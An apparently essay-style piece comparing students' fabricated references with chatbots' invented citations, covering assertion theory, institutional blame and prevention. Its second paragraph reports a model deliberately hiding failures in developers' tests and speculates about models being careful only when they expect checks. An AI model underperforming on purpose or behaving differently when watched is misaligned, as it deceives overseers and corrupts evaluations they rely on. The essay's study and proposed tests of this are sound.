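Stating the scoring rule in the question comes closer to deterrence. Models abstained more when the instructions mentioned a penalty, even though none would follow. The instruction therefore resembles a reminder given to students before a test more than a real threat of punishment.

Current reasoning systems may come closer still. If a model could recognise when developers were checking its references, it could be careful only then, as a student might be with a teacher. GPT-6 Astra hid deliberate failures in some of OpenAI's tests, but nobody has shown that a model invents more references when it doesn't expect them to be checked. A fairly easy test would be to tell a model, in half of the requests, that a librarian will look up every reference.

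### Whether a model can answer for what it writes

Punishing a student makes sense partly because he vouched for the source. The Conversation explains this with the difference between trust and reliance. If you trust a friend to water your tulips and she carelessly lets them die, you may rightly feel betrayed, whereas you may be disappointed by a sprinkler that fails but not betrayed by it. According to what philosophers call the assurance theory, telling people something involves trust, as with the friend, because the speaker takes responsibility for its truth.

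It isn't clear that a chatbot can vouch for anything. Schlangen (2025), a linguist at Potsdam, argues in lecture slides that assertion requires personhood, that language models aren't persons, and that they therefore don't assert. He also gives the reverse argument, that if models do assert, they must be persons. Anyone who rejects both conclusions has to give up the idea that only a person can assert. Schlangen concludes that chatbots produce only "loose talk".

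*Chatting with Bots* (2024) finds some reason to think that current chatbots assert things, but also weighty objections, and settles on an in-between category, "proto-assertors". Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, goes further than the objectors and argues that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless and that we make believe it means something. He says we can still learn about the world from it, and connects this with how we learn from scientific instruments. On that view, the Kallajoki reference is more like a wrong thermometer reading than a lie.

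A person can still vouch for the output. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) discuss "proxy assertions", which an AI system generates on behalf of a human. The idea fits a student who hands in ChatGPT's bibliography under her own name, because she is vouching for it. Alkaissi and McFarlane fit it poorly, since they were the ones asking ChatGPT. The only other party it could have been asserting for is OpenAI, where nobody had chosen the reference or knew of it.

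Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that proxies can't fill this gap, because speech creates commitments between particular speakers and listeners, and the user wasn't talking to the company. To him, responsibility seems to fit the chatbot best, so either chatbots don't speak or we have to broaden our notion of responsibility.

Broadening it would achieve little at present, since a chatbot that accepted the blame would lose nothing. Chatbots routinely produce text in the form of an apology because people say such things, but Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, in *Chatbot apologies*, give reasons to doubt that a chatbot is the kind of agent that can apologise. Unlike early chatbots, a system with search can at least look up the right reference after apologising for a false one, so the user can get a correction whether or not anyone has taken responsibility.

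### How institutions assign blame

Universities and publishers avoid most of this by holding a person responsible. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises academic journals, says an AI tool can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for a paper. The human authors are responsible for all of it, including any parts that a tool produced. Edith Cowan University tells students that they are responsible for whatever they submit.

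This settles who must answer for a false reference, but not what the student did wrong, which can depend on the wording of the rules. Camden County College's handbook defines fabrication as intentional and mentions an "intent to deceive", so a student who believed ChatGPT would seem innocent of it. Montclair State University forbids "falsifying or inventing" a citation, and a student who copied one could say that she invented nothing. Rowan University gives including a non-existent source as an example of fabrication, without mentioning intent in that example, which seems to cover her whatever she believed.

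A rule like Rowan's puts a careless student in the same category as Leo. It would be fairer to hold every student responsible for a false reference as poor scholarship, and to charge with fabrication only those who knew it was false or didn't care whether it was. A panel can't tell from the reference alone whether a student was careless or fabricated it, but it might be able to from her drafts and her conversation with the chatbot, if she kept them.

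Better systems could make it harder to judge how much to blame a student for a false reference. It is more reasonable to trust a chatbot that has searched an index than one that answers from memory, so a student misled by a chatbot that searches has a better excuse. But looking up a title is as easy as ever, and most students have now been warned that chatbots can make up references.

The rules of universities and journals don't help someone who only reads the answer. If a patient asks a chatbot for articles about a drug and gets a made-up one, there is no student or author to blame. Only the developer is left to blame, and these rules don't apply to developers.

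### Prevention without a shared mind

Looking up each reference catches a non-existent work whether a student or a model made it up. Accepting three good sources instead of insisting on five gives a student less reason to invent the other two, and should also make a model less likely to invent them. Neither measure depends on students and models thinking alike, so the comparison can guide prevention even if they don't.

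The comparison with people is less helpful for measures that work through a person's feelings or motives. Some of the research that Burrus and colleagues review suggests that shame deters students more than formal penalties do. Routledge traces students' dependence on AI partly to standardised, high-stakes assessments on large courses where staff hardly know them, and wants teaching that motivates students to do their own work. More interesting coursework is unlikely to make a model invent fewer references. A lecturer also can't retrain a student to abstain more often, as a developer can with a model.

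A measure that works on models is therefore worth trying on students, but it may not work. A lecturer could tell half of her class that each suitable source earns one mark, a gap earns nothing, and a work that doesn't exist loses three. She could give the other half the usual instructions, then look up every reference. If the first half handed in shorter lists with fewer made-up references, that would be direct evidence that students respond to the same incentive as models.
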